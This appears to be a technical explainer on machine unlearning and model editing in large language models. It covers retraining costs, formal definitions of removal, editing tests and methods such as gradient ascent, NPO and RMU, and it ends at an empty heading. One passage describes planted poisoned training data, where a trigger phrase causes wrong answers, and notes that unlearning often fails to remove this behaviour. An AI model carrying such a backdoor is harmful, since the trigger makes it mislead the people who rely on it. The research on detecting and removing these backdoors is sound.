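# Machine unlearning and model editing: changing large generative models without full retraining

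## Why change a trained model instead of retraining it?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data, knowledge or behaviour from an AI model after training. Model editing changes a model's response to particular facts while trying to leave everything else alone. Researchers in both fields work mostly on large generative models, which produce text or images on request, and mainly want to avoid the cost of retraining them. The organisers of the U&ME workshop (2025), which covers both fields, say it is prohibitively expensive to retrain such a model from scratch each time someone uncovers a safety risk or the requirements change.

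### How training sets the weights

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its weights, also called parameters, and even a small current model has several billion of them. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the calculation returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts from random weights. The developer runs a passage through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that really follow, and computes a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. The training program moves every weight a short step the other way:

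θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over the whole training text. Image generators learn a different task with the same kind of step.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models with publicly released weights, shows the scale of training. In the first stage, called pretraining, Meta used about 15 trillion tokens of text, with each token averaging nearly four characters in English. This stage gives the model its grammar and most of its knowledge of the world. A second stage turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small, chosen dataset, here example requests with good answers.

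It also includes preference training, which starts from pairs of answers to the same request, one of which people liked better. Meta used a form called direct preference optimization. For a request x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log p(a|x)/p₀(a|x) − log p(b|x)/p₀(b|x) ] )

where p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of it from before the stage began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as probability moves from b to a. Nobody has to write down what was wrong with b, which makes the method convenient for faults that people recognise easily and define badly.

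### Why a fact has no single place

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. At each position a list of d numbers, the vector x, represents the text so far. The feed-forward layer computes

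m = f(x Kᵀ), then y = m V

K and V are matrices of weights with one row for each entry of m, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. y is the sum of the rows of V, each multiplied by its coefficient mᵢ. The model adds y to x and passes the result to the next layer.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues interpret this as a lookup in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each row of K is a key, and its coefficient is large when x resembles it. The matching row of V is the value that the lookup returns. By their count, feed-forward layers contain two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. By contrast, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the coefficients m "keys". That usage suits model editing, where well-known methods change V so that a given m produces a new y. The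 eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 14,336 key-value pairs each, or about 459,000 in all. Its version of f needs a third matrix, and its feed-forward layers contain about 5.6 billion of the eight billion weights.

Geva and colleagues studied what the pairs respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that produced the largest coefficients for each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages that end in the word "substitutes", while many in the upper layers were topics, such as television shows. The values in the upper layers also had some ability to predict the next token. A value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed the passage with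 the largest coefficient for its key in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

The same experiments suggest that a fact can't be removed by finding and blanking out a single pair. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. The output combined many pairs, each of which also contributed to the outputs for other inputs. The model was small by present standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models, but those also sum over many pairs and layers.

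The way training works makes matters worse. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses a linear layer trained by gradient descent directly as a function of its training examples. In simplified form, a finished weight matrix is

W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where W₀ is the random start and each Δ is the step that one batch of text caused. Every document has left a trace, then, but the trace is spread over the whole matrix. Could a developer who had kept records simply subtract the steps that belong to an unwanted document? Only as an approximation. Each step depended on the weights as they stood at that moment, and therefore on everything the model had processed earlier. Without the document, all the later steps would have come out differently, and the sure way to learn how is to run the training again.

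A model usually learns a fact from more than one document. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that a fact or an ability may derive from records nobody has identified, and that a convenient list of examples to forget can leave some of them out.

### What people want to change

Suppose a model gives out a private person's home address. The person wants the address removed, not replaced with another, and doesn't want a reworded question to bring it back. Developers try to prevent such cases. For example, Meta removed web domains with large amounts of personal information from the Llama 3 data, but a filter on whole domains can easily miss one address on an otherwise ordinary site.

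A change of office-holder poses a different problem, because the old answer was correct when the model was trained. Llama 3's pretraining text ran to the end of 2023. By the time Meta published the Llama 3 paper on 23 July 2024, Keir Starmer had replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. The user needs an edit that updates the model's answer about the prime minister and its answers to related questions, such as who leads the cabinet.

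A developer may also want to align a model's behaviour with a standard, for example by making a model that produces toxic text too readily do so less often. No particular document or fact is the cause, and the model should still be able to recognise an insult when a moderator asks about one. Success is a matter of degree, and preference training is the usual tool. Researchers developed unlearning mainly to remove specific training data and editing to correct facts, though they have tried each method on the other problems as well.

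### The cost of starting again

A standard rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training as 6 × weights × tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits the rule to Kaplan and colleagues (2020). Passing a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. For a model that uses only part of its weights on each token, only the active weights count.

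Take eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, as in the smallest Llama 3 model. (Meta's paper gives the total for the family, and Interconnects' *Llama 3* quotes Meta's statement that this model in particular trained on up to 15 trillion.) The rule gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

which agrees with the estimate of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, a fair-sized collection of examples, takes

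6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

or 1.5 million times less. In machine time the gap is just as plain. A copy of Meta's model card that NVIDIA hosts puts the training of the updated version, Llama 3.1, at 1.46 million hours on a single graphics processor. At the same efficiency the fine-tuning run would last about one hour.

Training a frontier model takes far more computation, though how much more is uncertain because the companies do not publish the figures. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10²⁷ operations, some 1,400 times the small Llama model. A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's site still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a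 year since 2020. But according to a forum post by backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, though that is still about 140 times the small Llama model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million processor-hours for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and at that rate a run of 10²⁷ would occupy 100,000 of the same chips for about eleven months. Newer chips shorten this, but not enough that a company would repeat the run to remove one person's address.

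A developer that already plans to train a new model can save up removal requests and leave the documents out of the next dataset at almost no extra cost. This seems reasonable for some updates, but it does not stop the current model from outputting a person's address in the meantime, and it does not change copies of released weights that others have already downloaded.

### The alternatives

Several methods change a model without retraining it from scratch. One is continued pretraining, which trains the model on more raw text with the original next-token task. Meta, for example, judged the value of small datasets by training a half-trained model with eight billion weights on 40 billion tokens per run. Each run takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

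Fine-tuning can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. The common form of addition is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe as freezing the original matrix W₀ and training two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were

W = W₀ + BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. In the small Llama model, a feed-forward matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 has 58.7 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 295,000, or about 200 times fewer. Training the adapter instead mostly saves memory, because each training example still has to pass through the whole model. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

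Retrieval and output filters both leave the weights unchanged. Retrieval adds current documents to the model's input when it answers, while an output filter checks the model's text before it reaches the user. Meta released a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to check both inputs and outputs. The table compares these options for the eight-billion-weight model.

| Option | Approximate cost | Do the weights change? | What it can promise |
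|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 7.2 × 10²³ operations, then post-training again | Yes, from a fresh start | The excluded documents have no influence, provided the developer found every copy |
| Continued pretraining | 1.9 × 10²¹ for 40 billion tokens | Yes | Broad new knowledge; old knowledge may fade or stay |
| Fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ for 10 million tokens | Yes, or only an adapter | Better results on the chosen task, nothing about other tasks |
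| Preference training | About a third more per token than fine-tuning, for the frozen copy | Yes, or only an adapter | Unwanted answers become rarer |
| Unlearning | Usually close to fine-tuning | In most methods | The target is harder to bring out; whether it has gone needs testing |
| Model editing | Small: a computed change to a few matrices | In most methods, a few of them | A new answer to a particular question; its consequences need testing |
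| Retrieval | No training; 1.6 × 10¹³ per answer for 1,000 extra tokens | No | Current documents that anyone can correct or delete; the old answer stays in the weights |
| Output filter | A check on every answer | No | Blocks what the filter recognises; the knowledge stays |

The method in the table with the strongest guarantee also takes the most computation. Retrieval and filtering add computation to every answer, but the total grows slowly. About 30,000 answers with 1,000 extra tokens each use as much arithmetic as the one fine-tuning run. Retrieval looks like the natural choice for the new prime minister, but it helps little with the leaked address, because the problem is that the weights already contain it.

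### How fine-tuning damages other abilities

A model can be fine-tuned on examples in which it declines to give the address or names the right prime minister, but the loss covers only those examples. The model uses the same weights for arithmetic and French grammar. A training step that improves the new answers can damage both of these abilities, and the loss will not reflect that damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *CapTrack* (2026) traces the literature on it back to 1989.

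The risk of forgetting is greatest when the new material is least familiar to the model. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the forgetting that one training step can cause. At a constant learning rate, the bound is largest when the loss is high, typically early in the run, so the paper adapts the learning rate to the loss. A name or fact the model has never seen also produces high loss, which is a problem for anyone who wants to update facts by fine-tuning. The older remedy is to mix some of the original training text into the new dataset, but outsiders can rarely do this because most developers keep at least part of that text private.

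Estimates of how much fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that scores for these abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average, with losses in following instructions and in understanding other languages. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tabulates earlier studies, one of which found a drop of about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another a drop of about 10%, while a third found that some models deteriorated sharply and others hardly at all. These figures come from different models, datasets and tests, so they do not really contradict each other. But most studies, as *CapTrack* notes, have measured only a small fraction of what people use a model for. A good exam score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model's other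 abilities are intact.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning removes these abilities or only suppresses them. One study in the same table attributes the decline mainly to a weaker capacity to follow instructions. Another, by Kotha and colleagues (2024), concludes that fine-tuning skews how the model infers which task it has been given and leaves the underlying ability in place. If this is right, a model can stop showing an ability that its weights still contain, and an address that someone has fine-tuned the model to withhold could likewise remain in the weights.

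## What counts as a successful removal or update?

A model can stop outputting information, such as an address, that its weights still contain, so its answers alone rarely show whether a removal has worked. Unlearning researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Editing researchers have no equivalent standard and score the edited model's answers directly.

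### Matching a model that never trained on the data

Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and D∖S the retain set, meaning everything in D except S. Write A(D) for the model that the training procedure A produces from D, and U for the unlearning method, which starts from that model. Because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, two runs on the same data end with different weights, and it makes no sense to demand a match with one particular retrained model. The comparison has to be with the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. Exact unlearning requires

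Pr[ U(A(D), S) ∈ R ] = Pr[ A(D∖S) ∈ R ]

for every set R of possible weights. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) credits this definition to Ginart and colleagues (2019). R could be, for example, all the weights with which a model gives the address in reply to a particular question. The definition therefore covers behaviour as well as weights, and it covers every possible question at once. Agreement with the reference on a finite list of prompts falls short of it, as Xu and colleagues stress.

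For deep networks, exact unlearning usually takes too much computation or costs too much accuracy. The common relaxation, from Neel and colleagues (2021), borrows its form from differential privacy, a method of limiting how much any one record can affect a result:

Pr[ U(A(D), S) ∈ R ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(D∖S) ∈ R ] + δ

Pr[ A(D∖S) ∈ R ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ U(A(D), S) ∈ R ] + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small fixed allowance for exceeding that limit. When both are zero, the definition is exact again.

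Suppose retraining would lead to some outcome with probability 0.20, and take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, the first inequality limits the probability for the unlearned model to at most 1.65 × 0.20 + 0.01, or 0.34. The second requires it to be at least (0.20 − 0.01) / 1.65, or about 0.115. Because δ is 0.01, the unlearning method may produce a model that gives the address in up to 1% of runs even if retraining would never produce one. The guarantee is very weak when ε is large. At ε = 3, the permitted range for the same outcome runs from about 0.01 to 0.96 (the upper limit comes from applying the second inequality to the opposite outcome).

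These are probabilities over repeated runs of training and unlearning, and retraining a large model hundreds of times to estimate them is impractical. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a looser form that still compares the unlearned model with one retrained on D∖S, but permits any measure of distance between their weights or outputs, with a tolerance that the researcher states.

### Why correct removal can leave the answer intact

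A retrained model can often answer questions about examples it never trained on. How much an example matters to the model's answer on that same example is its memorization score:

mem(i) = Pr[ a model trained on D gives yᵢ for xᵢ ] − Pr[ a model trained on D without example i gives yᵢ for xᵢ ]

where xᵢ is the input and yᵢ its label in the training data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use the example of a cat photo with the label "chair". Say that 98% of models trained with this photo call it a chair, compared with 1% of models trained without it. The score is 0.97. For an ordinary photo with the label "cat" the figures might be 99% and 97%, for a score of 0.02. After correct removal of both photos the model should stop calling the first cat a chair, but it should go on recognising the second.

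Measuring these scores directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated them by training 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. For each photo, they compared the roughly 1,400 models that had trained on it with the 600 or so that had not. About 32% of the photos scored 0.3 or more, and these were mostly unusual or mislabelled. Removing any one of the other photos would make a fairly small difference to the model's answer on that photo.

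However, adding the scores of single examples does not give the score of the group. If two web pages contain the same address, each has a low score because removing it alone changes little, but removing both may remove the address from the model. One example can also affect the model's answer on another, which Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a training photo strongly affected accuracy on a test photo. Correct removal can therefore change almost nothing, change only the answers on the forget set, or damage other answers too, depending on what the examples contributed.

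Feldman and Zhang worked with image classifiers, but an experiment on language models suggests the same conclusion. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. When the researchers deleted these passages from the data and trained again from scratch, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

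For every such passage they looked up, the researchers found near-copies in the data, such as surname pages that repeat the same text with a different family name. Liu and colleagues also tried a much harsher filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target. It removed about 31% of the training data, but the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages, so gaps in the forget set don't seem to explain every completion. Many of these passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A home address is harder to predict than the next Roman numeral, so a retrained model that still gives it has probably learned it from another copy.

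### Two opposite meanings of "unlearning"

Triantafillou and colleagues call everything described so far "untraining". They borrow a distinction from statistics, where training reduces error on a finite dataset and learning means doing well on the distribution the data came from. They argue that unlearning should likewise generalise beyond the forget set S. Let S_full be all the training examples of some concept or behaviour, of which S is only a sample. Untraining aims for a model like A(D∖S), while unlearning aims for one like A(D∖S_full).

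Yoon and colleagues propose the reverse. They reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified set of training examples, which is what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and sort the other uses of the word into five groups:

- Likelihood suppression lowers the probability of unwanted text.
- Representation obfuscation scrambles the model's internal activity on a topic, so that its answers become uninformative.
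- Knowledge editing overwrites an answer with another.
- Behavioural refusal trains the model to decline.
- Inference-time interventions, such as filters, leave the weights alone.

Yoon and colleagues describe this as a taxonomy by intent and accept that its groups overlap, though several of the groups look more like techniques than intents.

Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data, in which methods designed to remove a complete set of corrupted examples failed badly when the developer had found only some of them. The usual tests can also mislead. A membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular example was in the training data, may find no trace of the forget set (the examples chosen for removal) in a model that still retains the whole concept from other examples.

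Their definition leaves S_full ambiguous. Ten insults from a web forum could be a sample of insults, of that forum's slang, or of rude English in general, and each interpretation gives a different reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and concede that a partial forget set does not determine the concept. They also exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, because no natural subset of the data accounts for them.

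Yoon and colleagues' argument is strongest on scoring. Many studies rate unlearning as better the less a model's answer overlaps with the original one. A model that refuses every question therefore gets a perfect score, while a model retrained without the data would score lower because it would still get some of the words right. If the claim is that data was removed, a method should not be able to score better than that retrained model. The TOFU benchmark supplies a retrained model for comparison, but some later studies used TOFU and left the comparison out.

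The argument is less decisive about the name itself. If a developer can list every example of a concept, the list is a precisely specified forget set and the two proposals coincide, as Triantafillou and colleagues note. When nobody can write the list, Yoon and colleagues treat the request as a policy about what the model may say, while Triantafillou and colleagues keep the retrained model as an ideal. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) give some support to the policy view in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that a developer can exclude a particular picture of Spiderman from the training data, but that "Spiderman" as a concept is a pattern across many examples, and there is no obvious way to turn its removal into a task for an algorithm. They also distinguish removing a concept from suppressing outputs, which Triantafillou and colleagues leave aside.

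| Aim | What success means | Term in Triantafillou and colleagues | Term in Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data removal | The model resembles one retrained without the listed examples | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| Concept removal | The model resembles one retrained without any example of the concept | Unlearning | Suppression, obfuscation or editing, depending on the method |
| Output suppression | The model or system does not produce the unwanted content | None | Suppression, refusal or inference-time intervention |

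Triantafillou and colleagues consider the objection that the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" already mark the difference. They reply that it is unclear whether these terms describe the procedure or the result, since a method that takes individual examples as input may remove a whole concept or change nothing. Tying each term to a standard of success, as in the table, seems to resolve most of this ambiguity. They also consider the objection that each paper could state its own problem, and answer that common definitions make it easier to apply findings from one paper to another. This answer is less persuasive because the field received two contrary definitions in the same year.

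Yoon and colleagues answer five objections. One is that "make the model forget X" naturally includes safety policies, and they reply that such policies depend on choices the training data cannot determine. Another is that it is enough for the model not to answer. They agree where exposure is the only concern, but warn that suppressed material can return after a reworded question or a little more training. Where retraining is too expensive, they would accept a stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model from before the data was added. They also discuss whether a retrained model is desirable, since it may invent an answer or repeat the right one from another source. They consider both to be proper results of data removal, and they regard a requirement that the model not answer as a policy.

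The last objection is that "unlearning" could stay as an umbrella term with qualifiers. Yoon and colleagues accept this as long as each qualifier specifies what counts as evidence. With this large concession, the two papers differ mainly in terminology, since both require a reference model for a claim of removal.

### Abilities that come from the forget set

Suppose a developer, without permission, trains a model on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every question in that dataset but still keep the general skill it gained. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond its examples.

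The definition of data removal can require a model to lose part of a useful skill. If the original model solves 70% of new problems and a model retrained without the solutions solves 50%, a correctly unlearned model should solve about 50%, even if everyone involved would prefer 70%. If the retrained model also solves 70%, the unlearned model should keep the skill. A suitable test would compare the unlearned and retrained models on new problems. Without a retrained model as a reference, it is hard to say how much of the skill came from the disputed solutions, so the judgment rests largely on what is plausible.

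Poisoned data are a clearer case because an attacker plants examples to cause behaviour that goes beyond the examples themselves, such as wrong answers whenever a trigger phrase appears. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which the forget set consisted entirely of planted examples and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

### Four tests of an edit

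Editing researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. A false fact is convenient for testing because the unedited model is unlikely to give the new answer.

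Let f₀ be the original model and fₜ the model after t edits. The tests use four lists of prompts: E has the edited prompts, N has rewordings of them, C has questions whose answers follow from the edits, and O has unrelated questions. Writing 1[…] for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, the scores are

reliability = average over (x, y) in E of 1[ fₜ's top answer to x is y ]

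generality = average over (x, y) in N of 1[ fₜ's top answer to x is y ]

portability = average over (x, y) in C of 1[ fₜ's top answer to x is y ]

locality = average over x in O of 1[ fₜ(x) = f₀(x) ]

Triantafillou and colleagues mention a familiar example from the editing literature, which moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The tests might then include these prompts:

| Test | Prompt | Answer that passes |
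|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | Rome |
| Generality | The landmark known as the Eiffel Tower can be found in | Rome |
| Portability | The country that contains the Eiffel Tower is | Italy |
| Locality | The Louvre is located in the city of | Paris, if the original model said so |

A model that correctly answers the edited prompt, eight of ten rewordings and three of ten questions about consequences has a reliability of 1, a generality of 0.8 and a portability of 0.3. Ren and colleagues find that studies often leave out portability, so many would not detect that this model gets most consequences wrong. Unlike the other scores, locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's rather than with the correct ones, so if the original model placed the Louvre in Lyon, the edited one should too.

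Sequential editing applies edits one after another and tests all of them after the last one, so an early edit that a later one has overwritten counts as a failure. But all the scores except locality depend only on the model's top answer. "Paris" could remain a close second for the Eiffel Tower's location, so a model could pass every test with the old association largely in place. Xu and colleagues therefore hold that an edit supports a claim of removal only as far as someone has tested for what remains of the old fact.

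### What the two fields share, and who sets the scope

Despite these differences, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, put both tasks in nearly the same form. For a question x whose old answer is y, an edit to a new answer y* should give

f_new(x) = y* inside the scope, and f_new(x) = f₀(x) outside it

while unlearning should give

f_new(x) ≠ y inside the scope, and f_new(x) = f₀(x) outside it

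If y* is a refusal such as "I don't know", the edit also satisfies the unlearning condition. Performance on the forget set then corresponds to reliability, and performance on the retain set corresponds to locality. Li and colleagues use this correspondence to test editing methods on unlearning tasks.

The second pair of conditions, though, defines output suppression better than data removal. A retrained model may still give y inside the scope, as it did for many of the passages that Liu and colleagues deleted. Its answers outside the scope may also differ from the original model's because of cross-influence. Li and colleagues justify the refusal by noting that instruction-trained models usually express ignorance about unfamiliar material, but a retrained model might invent an address instead.

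Success also depends on where the scope ends. In editing, whoever compiles the test lists decides this. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. After the edit that moves the tower to Rome, the model should place the fair in Rome if that question is in C, but in Paris if it is in O. Yoon and colleagues describe a similar problem in removal. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. A knowledge graph, which records facts as links between entities, can make the choice explicit, but someone still has to decide how many links to follow.

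Requests to forget a person are no clearer. "Forget Stephen King", in another of their examples, could refer to his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Even a request about the private person with the leaked address has several readings. The developer could remove the page that published the address, in which case the reference would be a model retrained without that page. Removing every document that names her is another option, but it might also remove a court report and some of the model's information about her colleagues. The developer could instead forbid the address in any output, whatever the training data contain, and then no retrained model can serve as the reference. If a second website also carries the address, a model that learned it there and outputs it would satisfy a request to remove the page but violate a ban on the address.

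Xu and colleagues propose that a removal request state the target, who authorised the removal, which parts of the system it covers and how long it must last. They also propose setting limits on the target's remaining influence, the loss of useful performance and the change in unrelated answers before anyone judges the result. A missing test counts as missing evidence, not as a pass, so a developer who has asked the model for the address only in English cannot claim that the removal works in French.

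## How is a language model made to forget?

Most unlearning methods for language models are fine-tuning with an unusual loss. Xu and colleagues write the general form as

J = λ₁ · L_forget + λ₂ · L_retain + γ · Ω

L_forget falls as the model loses the unwanted material, L_retain is an ordinary loss on examples the model should still handle, and Ω penalises distance from the original weights. Many methods omit Ω, and the earliest omits both L_retain and Ω. Methods differ mainly in L_forget.

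### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss and minimises

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y|x)

where y is the unwanted answer to x, so every step makes that answer less likely. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace the idea to earlier work on classifiers. They name two drawbacks: the result depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and the model can lose much of its general ability.

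Both drawbacks have to do with gradient ascent's lack of a natural stopping point. A language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training pushes the right token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. This factor shrinks from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, so training settles as the model improves. Gradient ascent pushes the score down in proportion to the same factor, which grows as p falls and reaches 0.99 at p = 0.01. Because the push doesn't fade and log p has no lower limit, the run never settles, and the developer has to decide when to stop it.

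Gradient ascent also changes weights that the model needs for everything else. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reports a test in which a model with seven billion weights had to forget four Harry Potter books but still answer questions about the series drawn from a fan encyclopedia. The score, out of 100, measures the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones. The original model scored 67.0 on the questions it should still answer. After gradient ascent, it scored 0 on both those questions and the ones about the books.

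### Gradient difference

The obvious repair is to train on material worth keeping at the same time. Gradient difference, which goes back to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), minimises

L_GD = −γ · (average loss on the forget set) + α · (average loss on the retain set)

A common variant replaces the second term with a penalty on changes to the model's next-token probabilities for the retain examples. This protects the model's existing answers, even where they differ from the dataset.

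The first term, the negated forget loss, can still fall without limit, while the second, the retain loss, cannot go below zero. If both coefficients are 1 and training raises the forget loss from 10 to 50 and the retain loss from 1 to 5, the total falls from −9 to −45. That counts as a large improvement, even though the model has become worse on the data it should retain. In the Harry Potter test, gradient difference scored 0.13 on the questions the model should still answer, barely better than 0.

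The two terms can also pull the weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a remedy by Bu and colleagues, who scale both gradients to the same length before combining them so that a huge forgetting gradient can't dominate. The choice of retain set still matters, because the set can only protect abilities that its examples exercise.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the forgetting term itself. Their method, negative preference optimization or NPO, takes the loss of direct preference optimization and drops the preferred answer, leaving only the rejected one. Let r be the new probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability under the original model. Then

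L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

With β = 0.1 this loss starts at about 13.9, when r = 1, and cannot fall below 0. Its gradient is

∇L_NPO = [ 2r^β / (1 + r^β) ] · ∇ log p(y|x)

Gradient ascent has the same gradient, but with the bracketed weight replaced by 1. The table gives the bracketed weight for three values of β.

| r | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.05 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.5 |
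|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

Because r is calculated over the whole answer, it can become very small even when the probability of each token falls much less. If the probability of each token in a 20-token answer halves, r is about one in a million. If each falls to a tenth, r is 10⁻²⁰ and the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.02. Every example has its own r, so those that the model has largely forgotten stop contributing while training continues on the rest. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

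The original NPO paper proved that the method diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but NPO can still damage abilities the model should keep. In the Harry Potter test, the model's score on questions it should still answer fell by about two thirds, to 23.7.

NPO's weight also starts at 1 for every answer, regardless of how well the model knew it. SimNPO, by Fan and colleagues (2024), drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability per token. If q is the geometric mean probability of a token in the answer, the weight becomes 2q^β / (1 + q^β), divided by the number of tokens, leaving aside an adjustable margin. With β = 4.5, the weight before dividing by the number of tokens is 1 for a fully memorised answer (q = 1), 0.08 at q = 0.5 and 0.001 at q = 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on answers the model has memorised. SimNPO kept a score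 of 48.3 in the Harry Potter test.

### Representation misdirection

All these losses act on the probability of particular sentences. That suits a list of unwanted answers better than a whole subject such as dangerous biology. Also in 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which acts on the vectors inside the model instead. Let h be the vector that represents the text so far at a chosen layer, and h₀ the same vector in the original model. The loss is

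L_RMU = average over the forget text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over the retain text of ‖h − h₀‖²

where u is a random vector that the developer draws once and c sets its length. The first term drives the model's internal activity on the subject toward a meaningless point, and the second holds everything else in place. In the standard setup for a model with seven billion weights, only some weights in layers 5 to 7 change.

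*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that the first term penalises both the distance from the representations' mean to the target and their spread around that mean. For example, if the representations were the single numbers 1 and 3 instead of vectors, and the target were 10, the average squared distance to the target would be (81 + 49)/2, or 65. Of this, 64 is the squared distance from their mean, 2, to the target, and the remaining 1 is their spread. Minimising the loss therefore moves the representations to the target and makes them identical, so the later layers cannot distinguish one forgotten text from another.

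To see what else this erases, Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university subjects. The model then had to forget the occupations of 256 people but remember their subjects. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations nearly to chance, but accuracy on the subjects also fell, from 99% to 19%, where chance is 12.5%. Tuning the layer and the other settings did not solve this problem. This test is harder than most because the forget set and the retain set describe the same people. It is also realistic, since someone who wants her address removed may still want the model to describe her published work.

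Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression because it redirects the model's activity on a subject without trying to remove its knowledge of that subject. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, though these methods may not succeed.

### Three benchmarks

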